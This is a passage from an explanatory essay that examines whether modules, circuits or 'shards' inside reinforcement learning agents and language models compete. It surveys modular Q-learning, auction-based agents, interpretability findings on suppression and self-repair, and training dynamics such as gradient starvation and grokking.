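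The comparison has two weaknesses. The single learner had to approximate its Q-values with neural networks because there were too many situations to list, while the modules in the two best-scoring decentralized methods could use exact tables. Those two methods also used a genetic algorithm to search for the reward sizes that gave the robot the best overall score, so that score determined how much each value counted even though the modules never received it.

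### The agent that never moves

Adding Q-values can fail badly when each module learns as though it will control all of the agent's later actions. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an agent at a junction and a fruit two steps down each of three corridors. Each fruit has its own module, which gets a reward of 1 when the agent eats that fruit. The discount factor is 0.9.

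If the agent stays where it is for one step, every fruit is still two steps away. Each module predicts that the agent will then go straight to its own fruit, so staying has a total value of

3 × 0.9² = 2.43.

If the agent instead steps toward one fruit, that fruit is one step away and the other two are three steps away. The total is

0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.358.

Staying has the highest total, so the agent stays. At the next step its position and the totals are unchanged, so it stays again, and it never eats.

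The modules' predictions can't all come true. The best route reaches the fruits on steps 2, 6 and 10, for a total of 0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹, or about 1.88. The 2.43 counts three separate trips that start from the junction at the same time. Laroche and colleagues distinguish this problem from the old puzzle of a donkey that starves between two equally good options. Breaking ties at random would help the donkey, but it wouldn't help an agent for which staying has the highest score.

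With n fruits and a discount factor of γ, the agent gets stuck if

nγ² > γ + (n − 1)γ³.

Dividing by γ and rearranging gives (1 − γ)((n − 1)γ − 1) > 0. Since γ is less than 1, the condition holds when γ is greater than 1/(n − 1). The threshold is 0.5 for three fruits and 0.25 for five, so adding values makes the problem worse. Two fruits never cause it, but an agent with two values can get stuck if satisfying one makes the other impossible. Suppose γ is 0.9, each goal is worth 1, and reaching either ends the episode. Going to a goal scores 1, while waiting scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

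An agent that obeys one module at a time avoids the trap at the junction. Whichever module controls the first move brings the agent closer to that module's fruit. That module's Q-value then rises to 1 while the others' fall to 0.81, so it keeps control until the agent has eaten the fruit.

An agent that adds values can avoid the trap if its modules learn values based on what the whole agent will do. If the agent follows the best route, the three modules' values are 0.9, 0.59 and 0.39, a total of 1.88. Waiting for one step lowers each by 10%, reducing the total to 1.69, so the agent moves. The learning algorithm Sarsa updates a module's values using the action the agent takes next, while ordinary Q-learning uses the action that would be best for the module. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows that adding the values of Sarsa modules leads to the best overall policy, while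 adding the values of Q-learning modules can lead to a worse one.

Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result for modules that predict the joint policy, provided each module can see everything relevant to the agent's choices. In the junction, each module therefore needs information about all three fruits, although only one affects its reward. This removes a main advantage of dividing the agent, which was that each module had fewer situations to handle.

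Their experiments suggest that the repair can work even when each module receives only part of the state. In a maze game called Pac-Boy, the agent collects fruit worth 1 each and loses 10 when one of two randomly moving ghosts touches it. Each of the 75 possible fruit positions had its own module, which received only the agent's position and whether that fruit was there. With a discount factor of 0.9, when the modules did not take one another into account, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. The agent played nearly optimally when the modules estimated the joint policy.

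Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 also fixed the problem, but made the agent short-sighted. With random noise added to the rewards, the modules could no longer detect distant fruits reliably. The modules that predicted the joint policy performed better even when the variance of their noise was 100 times larger.

A third group of modules calculated their values as if the agent's later actions would be random. This also prevents the agent from getting stuck, but makes it too cautious. It would avoid crossing a bridge, for example, because random steps might take it over the edge. In Pac-Boy, this agent rarely ate all the fruit.

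Modules that learn under the joint policy meet one condition for bargaining, because their Q-values depend on what the other modules will make the agent do. But they can't withhold support to get a better result, because each module passes on its Q-values unchanged and the agent adds them up.

### Why arbitration can't meet every reasonable condition

Adding also requires the modules' rewards to be on comparable scales, as with the student's values. If a different programmer writes the wolf module and makes its rewards ten times as large as the food module's, the rabbit will mostly ignore food.

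In 2006, Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas argued that no arbitration rule can avoid all such problems. They treated the modules as voters and the actions as candidates, then applied a version of Arrow's theorem. As Simpkins and Isbell summarize the argument, an ideal rule would meet five conditions. Four are much like Arrow's, including that no module always gets its way. The fifth is that multiplying all of one module's Q-values by the same number doesn't change the agent's choice. No rule meets all five when the agent has three or more actions. Adding Q-values fails the fifth, and so does W-learning, because a module with larger rewards also has larger losses. The theorem shows that separately designed modules need some further information about how much each one should count, but it doesn't show that adding is a bad rule when the scales are comparable.

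Simpkins and Isbell supply that information through an arbitrator, a special module that is allowed to be a dictator. In their algorithm, Arbi-Q, the arbitrator has its own reward and learns which module to follow in each situation. The arbitrator never uses the modules' Q-values directly, so their scales don't matter. For the rabbit, the arbitrator receives a reward of 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step.

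In the experiments, multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten clearly lowered the score of an agent that added its modules' Q-values. It had no such effect on Arbi-Q, which had scored about as well as that agent when the modules' rewards were on the same scale. Arbi-Q's arbitrator learned to give control to the wolf module when the wolf was near and to the food module when the wolf was far away.

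This solves the engineering problem by making the modules more like skills that serve a single goal than values that compete. Someone now has to write the whole trade-off between eating and safety into the arbitrator's reward. Arbi-Q also follows only one module at a time, so it can miss a compromise that no module ranks first, such as the baby carrying the juice pouch to the adult.

### Making modules pay for control

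The three fruit modules could make impossible predictions because wrong predictions did not affect their influence. An auction can change this by charging modules for control. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) built agents from specialists that each bid for the right to perform one specific action.

They used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose acting now is worth 8 to one specialist and 5 to another. If both bid those values, the first wins, pays 5 and gains 3. Bidding 10 would change nothing, and bidding 4 would lose the auction. If the second specialist bid 9 instead, it would win but pay 8 for something worth 5 to it. Each specialist therefore does best by bidding its true value, whatever the other bids.

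The winner's income is the reward from the environment plus the discounted winning bid at the next step, so each specialist effectively sells the new situation to the next one. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and only the last move earns a reward, which is 0.8. The last specialist should bid 0.8, the one before it 0.72 and the one before that 0.648. These sales pass the reward backward, and each specialist needs to consider only its own profit. Chang and colleagues prove that bidding the true long-term value of each action is a Nash equilibrium, and that these bids produce the best policy for the whole agent.

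The auction also has bad equilibria. If acting is worth 1 to the first specialist and 2 to the second, they could bid 100 and 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second won't outbid it because that would mean paying 100 for something worth 2. The payments can also create money, because the previous winner receives the highest bid while the current winner pays only the second-highest. Chang and colleagues call the resulting inflated bids market bubbles.

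One way to keep money from appearing or disappearing is to give every specialist a clone. Two copies that value an action equally should make the same bid, so the second-highest bid equals the highest. In a corridor of six squares with a reward of 0.8 at the far end, agents without clones failed to find the best policy, while an agent with clones and balanced payments learned it fastest.

The auction also helped when the task changed. In one experiment, the specialists could open a door, go to a green goal or go to a blue goal. After the agent had learned to reach the green goal, the researchers moved the reward to the blue one. The auction agent adapted much faster than a single network choosing among the same three skills, and fewer of its weights changed.

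*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, describes an agent whose hypotheses bid to control its choices and keep their wealth from one decision to the next. Each hypothesis recommends a choice and bids its estimate of the reward. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. If it bid 5 and the reward is 3, it loses 2 units of wealth. A hypothesis can't bid more than it owns, so one that keeps overestimating eventually loses its influence. All hypotheses also receive a regular allowance, which gives poor ones a chance to bid again.

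Ngo's proposed auction for a subagent's plans relies on a similar incentive. But in both systems, every bidder earns the same kind of reward. The auctions select the bidder that can best serve one goal, and an exaggerated bid overestimates how well the bidder would serve it. If a food module and a safety module each earned money only from their own rewards, someone would first have to decide how much money a meal was worth compared with an escape, which is the same problem of scale that arises when the modules' values are added together.

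### One module for each need

An animal's needs offer a more natural division into values. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated an agent that had to keep four internal levels, similar to blood sugar or hydration, close to a target of 5. The levels started at 0.5 and each fell by 0.004 per step. Four resources, each concentrated in a different corner of a grid, could raise them.

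One version of the agent was a single network with one reward for all four needs. The other had a separate network for each need and added their Q-values. Both had about 1.09 million parameters and received the nearby squares and all four internal levels as input. The researchers measured the levels' total distance from their targets during the second half of a 30,000-step run.

The modular agent needed far less random exploration than the single network. Learning agents usually take many random actions at first to avoid settling on a poor policy too early. The single network improved as the researchers extended this period toward 10,000 steps, but the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no such period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module explores whenever another is in control. For example, while the agent pursues water, the food module learns about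 places it would not have chosen to visit.

These modules used Q-learning, so they could overrate their options in the way that traps the agent at the junction. The layout may have kept the agent from getting stuck here, because each step from the center brings it closer to two corners and farther from the other two. By the same calculation as before, such a step is always worth at least as much as staying.

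In a second experiment, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through the run. The modular agent kept the other three levels stable, while the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover. The two agents also had different reward formulas, so the modular agent's greater robustness may not be due to its separate modules alone.

A module's reward was the decrease in the square of its level's distance from the target. Bringing a level from 4 to 5 therefore earned 1² − 0² = 1. The single network's reward was the decrease in the square root of the sum of all four distances raised to the fourth power. With one level fixed 15 above its target and the others on target, the same improvement earned only

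√(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002.

The single network had therefore lost almost all incentive to manage the other three levels. A better test of the modules would give the single network the sum of their four rewards. The exploration result has a similar weakness, since the formulas also trade off needs differently in normal conditions. But the researchers gave both agents the discount factor that worked best for the single network, which should have favored it.

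The group's longer paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends the comparison to more environments. It reports that modular agents again explored without outside prompting, coped better with changes and kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew. It also suggests that these advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

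*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of research on agents that regulate internal needs, describes these modules as competing when the agent selects an action. In the 2022 experiments, however, the agent simply adds the modules' outputs. No module lowers another's output or changes its own in response. Dulberg and colleagues leave more complex arbitration, such as a learned system that changes the modules' weights, to future work.

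Bodily needs could provide such weights. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues propose that a circuit in the brain's basal ganglia learns separate values for different types of reward and combines them according to the body's state. Suppose one path has a food value of 3 and another has a water value of 2. An animal that gives both types a weight of 1 takes the first path. If thirst doubles the weight on water, the second path scores 4 and the animal switches at once, without further learning. An agent that had stored only a combined score for each path would have to relearn those scores.

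Developers of language models face a similar choice about where to combine values. A reward model can have several heads, each of which scores an answer for one quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. If developers add up the scores before using them in training, the language model learns from one number, as Dulberg and colleagues' single network does. The separate heads are then part of the training process and don't show that the language model itself has separate values. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) instead adds the logits of specialist models. This is closer to the greatest-mass method because the specialist models stay separate until the agent chooses.

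### From designed modules to shards

The experiments give some reasons why a divided agent might learn faster, but in all of them an engineer divided the agent into modules in advance. The forum post *selection processes for subagents* considers how modules might arise without an engineer. It suggests that a system trained to imitate people with conflicting preferences, under strong pressure to become an optimizer, might develop several agent-like modules. It also suggests that a training process that favors shallow circuits might favor modules that work in parallel. Both are hypotheses rather than experimental results.

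Unlike most of these modules, shards also have no rewards of their own. The same reward signal strengthens both the juice-shard and the adult-shard, so no designer has to convert between reward scales. If the juice-shard's bids are so large that the baby keeps missing better opportunities, further training in those situations should reduce its influence.

The overrating problem could still affect shards that formed in separate rooms, because each shard's bids were shaped by situations where it had no rival. A simple juice-shard wouldn't trap the baby, because it bids for crawling to the pouch and adds nothing to the score for staying still. The baby gets trapped only if the shards predict that the juice will still be available later and so bid for staying still too. Shards with more foresight are therefore more exposed to this failure, unless they can also predict one another.

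Reward would tend to correct the failure in rooms the baby visits often, because staying still brings neither juice nor play. In an unfamiliar room with many attractions, nothing would have adjusted the shards' predictions to one another or kept their bids in proportion.

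## Do circuits in language models compete with and suppress one another?

Researchers have identified many small circuits in language models and tested how they affect one another. Some push toward different outputs, and some weaken others. However, these conflicts are mostly over which word or fact comes next, and a circuit that weakens another may improve the network's overall predictions.

### How researchers test for suppression

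A transformer computes its logits from a running total of its components' outputs, so researchers can convert a single attention head's output into logits to see its direct effect, meaning which tokens it raises or lowers. They can also convert the running total partway through the network, a method known as the logit lens, to get a rough picture of the model's prediction at that point.

Researchers ablate a component, or remove it, to see how the final logits change. Setting its output to zero can disrupt later components that rely on its usual level, so researchers often replace the output with its average over many inputs. In activation patching, they replace it with the output that the component produced on a different input. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another.

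Suppose head A adds 3 to a token's logit, and a later head B subtracts 1 whenever A has promoted that token. A's direct effect is 3, but removing A lowers the logit by only 2, because B's subtraction also disappears. If B always subtracted 1, removing A would lower the logit by the full 3. B's direct effect is -1 in both cases, so a negative direct effect shows only that a head lowers a token's logit. Researchers need an intervention, such as removing A, to show that one component responds to another.

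### Heads that lower the right answer

The first well-studied case concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the right name, here "Mary", a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56.

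Most of the final answer comes from three "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads keep them from attending to John, the name that appears twice. When the researchers replaced the signal from these four heads with one from sentences about unrelated people, the name movers attended more to John and the gap between the two names' logits shrank. This is suppression in the strict sense, since the four heads change what the name movers do, but it is also cooperation, because the name movers need that change to pick the right name.

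Two other heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, attend to the right name and lower its logit. Replacing their outputs widened the gap between the names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it makes a mistake.

A year later, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what the layer-10 head does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. For 85% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this copy suppression, it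 kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

Copy suppression lowers a word's score by an amount that depends on how strongly earlier components have promoted the word. The earlier copying heads remain as active as before.

### Suppression as calibration

The main objection to treating these heads as rivals is that a network can benefit from a component that opposes the others. Suppose earlier heads give a repeated word a probability of 99%, but the word is right only 80% of the time, and only one other word is possible. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word, so it averages

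−0.8 × ln 0.99 − 0.2 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.93.

If a later head subtracts 3.2 from the repeated word's logit, the word's probability falls to about 80% and the average loss falls to 0.50. The later head makes the prediction worse when the repeated word is right, but the improvement in other cases outweighs this, so training on the shared loss would strengthen that head. Training could instead weaken the copying heads, but they may be useful at full strength in other contexts.

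The measurements from GPT-2 small fit this explanation. The layer-10 head reduces the model's overall loss and its overconfidence, while most other heads increase overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why such heads form, but they suggest that training may favor the heads because they reduce overconfidence or correct naive copying by earlier heads.

A third possibility is that they compensate for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, which tends to make the model predict that the current token will repeat. But weaker copy suppression also occurs in models that use separate matrices, so the shared matrix can't be the whole explanation.

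The head has a useful role in the network under all three theories, and none of them requires it to have a goal that conflicts with those of other heads.

### What happens after a head is removed

If two circuits were competing, removing the winner should let the loser determine the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the gap between the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, had begun to copy the right name. These heads promoted the same answer as the name movers, so they were substitutes rather than competitors.

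McDougall and colleagues later found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of this self-repair. With the name movers gone, there was less copying to suppress, so the negative heads lowered the right name's logit less. The backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other prompts. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made layer 20 contribute much more to the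 right answer. Several later layers that normally lowered the answer's logit also lowered it less. For most layers and prompts, replacing a layer's output changed the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect.

Some self-repair happens without any other component changing its output. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), trace part of it to the step that rescales the running total before the network computes the logits. Suppose one head adds 6 in the direction of the right answer, while the other components add 2 in that direction and 6 in a perpendicular one. The total has a length of √(8² + 6²) = 10, so when the network rescales it to a length of 1, the other components contribute 2/10 = 0.2 to the answer. Without the head, the length is only √(2² + 6²) ≈ 6.3, and the other components contribute 2/6.3 ≈ 0.32.

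If one component's influence increases after another is removed, this is therefore weak evidence that the removed component was suppressing it. The remaining component may be a substitute, or rescaling may have amplified it.

### Remembered facts against the prompt

A fact that a language model learned in training can also conflict with a statement in its prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested the GPT-2 small model on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favored the false answer from the prompt over the learned one in 96% of 10,000 cases. The false answer's lead appeared after the fifth of the model's 12 layers and grew in later layers.

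The heads that favored the true answer worked mainly by lowering the logit of the false one. Two of the most important were the same negative heads that Wang and colleagues had found. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* with 6,098 prompts, after removing many for which the model didn't know the fact. Multiplying the two negative heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

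A second version of the prompt ended with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone. With this prompt, the same intervention reduced false answers from 2,171 to 175 but increased true answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. In about 1,400 cases, the model now gave some other answer. If the heads had been strengthening the remembered fact, far more of the lost false answers should have become true. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, another reproducibility study, also concludes that heads favoring factual answers work through general copy suppression and don't specifically target false statements. The apparent contest between memory and the prompt is therefore partly a general suppression of repeated text, which helps memory whenever the prompt's answer is the one being repeated.

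The results also depend on the model and the topic. In GPT-2 small, the intervention made true answers more common than false ones in only a few categories, mainly cars and computers. Product names in these categories often begin with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator", so the prompt contains the true answer. In the newer and larger Llama 3.1 8B, either switching off the head that most favored the false answer or boosting the two heads that most favored the true one raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether Llama spreads this work over more heads or the logit lens missed the important ones.

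### Recognizing a name

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which some features inhibit others, affecting whether the model answers a question. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks something. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features that respond to familiar names inhibit this group, and the model answers "basketball". If the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the group isn't inhibited, and the model replies that it doesn't know.

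The researchers then activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin, and it replied that he plays chess. The same mechanism may explain some ordinary errors, in which a name is familiar enough to turn off the default but the model knows little else about the person. The evidence comes from changed answers to particular prompts, so it doesn't show how often the mechanism determines the answer in general use.

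This case is closer to a conflict between shards than the choice between "Mary" and "John" is, because declining and answering are different behaviors. But the arrangement is again useful to the whole model. The model declines unless there is evidence that it can answer correctly, and a single policy for avoiding false statements could include this switch.

### Two facts in one model

Models can also learn contradictory facts during training. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models further on invented biographies, half of them about people with two conflicting entries, such as different universities. They also trained versions on only one entry for each person. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, certainty about an answer rose steadily in both versions until about layer 40. After that, it kept rising in the version without conflicts and fell in the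 other. In the other three models, the conflict also showed only in the last layers.

Removing the 30 heads that contributed most to a model's answer switched it to the other stored answer in 43% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Amplifying the heads for the rival answer fivefold switched it in 84% to 99%. Both methods worked less often on real facts that change over time or are in dispute, with removal succeeding in 33% to 52% of cases and amplification in 48% to 78%.

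One possible reason is that fewer heads specialize in one of the two answers when the conflict is real. On average, specialized heads are only 1.3 to 2 times as common in synthetic conflicts, depending on the model, though Pham and colleagues describe them as far more common.

They also looked for a general circuit that handles such conflicts, by selecting heads that were important in at least half of the synthetic cases. Patching these heads changed the answer in 5% to 52% of synthetic cases and 3% to 29% of real ones. The search was rough and selected only five heads in GPT-2 XL, which may partly explain the weak effects. Pham and colleagues tentatively conclude that separate circuits retrieve the two facts and that the more strongly activated one determines the answer. If so, the circuits need not suppress each other, and their influences may simply add up.

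### Suppressed or outvoted?

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, in models that process both text and sound, the text circuit actively suppresses the audio circuit. The researchers gave two models a recording and a text that contradicted each other, and the models had to choose between the two versions. For example, the recording might say that closed stations appear in a normal font on a map, while the text says this of open stations. When the contradiction concerned an adjective, Qwen2-Audio followed the recording 33% of the time. After the researchers ablated the text circuit, this rose to 82%.

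With only two possible answers, however, removing the text circuit would have a similar effect if the text had merely outvoted the recording. A better test is whether the audio circuit has more influence when the text circuit is absent, which the same experiment can roughly measure:

| | Audio circuit ablated | Audio circuit intact |
|---|---|---|
| Text circuit intact | 13% | 33% |
| Text circuit ablated | 45% | 82% |

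The percentages are the shares of answers that followed the recording. The audio circuit multiplies the odds of such an answer by 3.3 with the text circuit intact and by 5.6 without it. If the circuits only added to the logits, the two factors should be about equal, so the difference suggests some suppression. The evidence is weak because these are shares across many different questions, not a model's probabilities on one question. The results on Qwen2-Audio's other three tasks point the same way, but those for the second model, Ultravox, are mixed.

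Cho and colleagues also copied the models' late-layer activity for the recording back into earlier layers. This raised the average share of answers that followed the recording from 35% to 46%. The models had therefore not lost the information, which is consistent with both suppression and outvoting.

### Layers that undo each other's work

Opposition inside language models may be much more common than these examples suggest. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (September 2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues reported that neighboring layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. If the two outputs are equally large, the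 second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added.

To check whether the second layer was responding to the first, the researchers changed how much of the first layer's output it received. Doubling the output made the second layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition almost in proportion. The second layer almost completely reversed the first layer's output along some directions but strengthened it by about half along others.

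Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might produce hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the first two. They didn't test this explanation, and they leave open whether the cancellation is efficient or a side effect of the architecture. But because it occurs at nearly every token in ordinary text, it looks more like a routine part of the computation than a conflict between layers with opposing aims.

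### Where one circuit ends and another begins

Claims about competition also depend on whether researchers have separated the circuits correctly. The usual method averages each connection's importance over many examples of a task and keeps the most important connections. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that this method can merge two mechanisms into one apparent circuit.

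They applied the method to a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. By their measure, the resulting circuit reproduced 92% of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions. Yet the circuit for addition alone was useless for the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions alone reproduced only 12% of the performance on addition. A researcher who saw only the combined circuit could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

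A single task can also involve several mechanisms. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two names and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. Four of those seven pairs were variants of the name-choosing task that Wang and colleagues had studied. Two mechanisms for one task need not compete, since different examples may activate them. But averaging over those examples could hide a conflict or create the appearance of one.

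The rule that settles a conflict may differ between models trained on the same data. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained small transformers on invented documents that repeated an outdated value several times and then stated the new value once. A model could answer correctly by choosing either the latest value or the rarest one. All 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate.

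The researchers then edited the documents so that the outdated value appeared once and the new one, still the latest, appeared many times. In one setting, three models that differed only in their random starting conditions shifted toward the outdated value in 10%, 48% and 98% of documents. Their behavior on ordinary documents did not reveal this difference. So when one source of information overrides another inside a model, the cause may be chance in training rather than a lasting priority.

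### What would show opposed ends?

To show that a circuit does more than correct errors, researchers would need two circuits that each promote a particular kind of outcome across many situations. They could then change the outcome the first circuit promotes while holding its confidence and accuracy fixed. If the second circuit only corrects overconfidence, it should suppress the first as much as before, but if it suppresses the first because their outcomes conflict, it should do so only when they conflict.

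Stronger evidence would be suppression that consistently protected one outcome in unfamiliar situations, even when this made the network's predictions or actions worse by the training standard. Finding that suppression sometimes raises the loss wouldn't be enough, because the negative heads in GPT-2 small do this whenever they make the correct name less likely, yet the same rule reduces the loss on average.

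The layer-10 head fails this test. It makes "love", "Adobe" and "Beijing" less likely whenever earlier components push the model to repeat them, so it doesn't consistently favor any particular outcome. Circuits that control behavior, such as declining or complying with a request, would be better candidates, because each could favor the same kind of behavior in many contexts.

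## Do circuits compete for strength during training?

Shard theory predicts that rewarded circuits grow stronger while rivals that seldom activate fade. Researchers have observed circuits displacing one another in small networks and, more recently, in language models. A circuit can lose its influence for several reasons, and much of it often stays in the network long after it stops affecting the output.

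### When one feature learns first

Gradient descent trains every part of a network on whatever error remains. Suppose every juice pouch has a bright color, with a signal strength of 3, and a faint logo, with a strength of 1, and a network learns to recognize pouches by these two features. If the weights on the color and the logo are a and b, the logit for "juice" is 3a + b. Each training step raises a in proportion to 3(1 − p) and b in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer.

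If both weights start at zero, a stays three times as large as b. When p reaches 99%, the logit is about 4.6, with 4.14 from the color and 0.46 from the logo. The error, 1 − p, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so the logo's weight now grows 50 times more slowly than at the start. Given a gray pouch with the logo, the network would assign the right answer a probability of only 61%.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" and showed that frequent features can starve rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) broadened the definition in *Gradient Starvation*, so that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified two-class network when two features differ in strength and appear in the same examples.

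They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates. After a small shift removed the overlap, it used only the horizontal one. Longer training, weight decay and several other common remedies did not change this, but penalizing large logits did, because it stopped the stronger feature from holding back the weaker one.

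Starvation keeps a circuit from growing but doesn't shrink an existing one. Starvation also requires the two features to appear together. If some pouches were gray, the network would make errors on them, and those errors would train the logo circuit. So a shard for unusual situations won't be starved if the stronger shard doesn't already handle those situations.

### Memorizing and generalizing

Training can also replace a circuit that already works. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples but does badly on new ones. Much later, without any additional data, it becomes accurate on the new ones too.

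*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied a network with 1,000 hidden neurons that received 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and had to output the product of three of them. It learned which three from 1,000 examples. After the switch, six or eight neurons, depending on the run, were enough to reproduce the whole network's predictions. Until shortly before the switch, these neurons' weights were about as large as the others'. They then grew rapidly, while the weights of most other neurons decayed toward zero.

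*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this kind of switch to weight decay, a form of regularization that penalizes the sum of the squared weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The paper proposes that the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but is learned more slowly, so it takes over late.

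For example, suppose the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 2 for each unit of logit and the generalizing circuit needs 1. To produce a logit of 10, the memorizing circuit alone has a squared norm of 20² = 400, and the generalizing circuit alone has 10² = 100. The total squared norm is smallest when the generalizing circuit contributes 8 and the memorizing circuit contributes 2, which gives 8² + 4² = 80, so the less efficient circuit shrinks but does not disappear.

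This assumes that a circuit's output is proportional to its weights. If the output grew with the cube of the weights, as it can in a three-layer circuit, the most efficient solution would use only the generalizing circuit. Varma and colleagues find both outcomes in a similar model, so the theory doesn't determine whether a losing circuit keeps a small share of the output or disappears.

A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, while a generalizing circuit doesn't. Below some critical amount of data, memorizing should therefore be more efficient, and training should favor it. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They took networks that were 100% accurate on new problems and continued training them on a small subset of the same data. When the subset was below the critical size,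 accuracy on the other problems fell to almost zero, and the strength of weight decay hardly affected the result. Near the critical size, at least six of 200 networks trained from scratch generalized only partially, including one that reached 83% accuracy.

This reversal is hard to reconcile with a simple version of shard theory in which success in training is enough to preserve a circuit. The generalizing circuit still produced the right answer on every remaining example, but it lost strength because another circuit could produce the same answers with smaller weights.

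Later experiments give the efficiency theory mixed support. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) analyzed 297 networks that grokked and found that the time until generalization was proportional to weight decay raised to the power −0.64, so doubling weight decay shortened it by about 36%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that networks that generalized ended with norms between 13.1 and 26.7, while those that only memorized ended with norms between 35.6 and 150.

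However, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay, in networks whose norms kept rising. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalized and then stopped generalizing after very long training on the original data without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their account did not fully explain grokking without weight decay, and suggested that gradient descent itself may favor efficient circuits. This could explain why the networks grokked, but not easily why some later stopped generalizing.

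### Rivals that share parts

Competing strategies can also help each other form. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labeled images followed by an unlabeled image of one of the same two characters. The network could copy the label from the matching image, which is in-context learning, or remember which label the character always had.

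To see which strategy the network was using, the researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence. If a character that had always been labeled 24 now appeared with 25, copying would give 25 and memory would give 24. Early in training, the network mostly copied the label from the sequence, a form of in-context learning. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and by the end the network always used the label it had memorized. But the final strategy was a hybrid, since it only worked well if the memorized label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

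Both strategies used the same second-layer attention heads to copy a label to the output, and these heads were still in use after in-context learning had disappeared from the network's behavior. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. When the researchers combined the final second layer with first layers from earlier in training, the network behaved much as it had at those earlier times.

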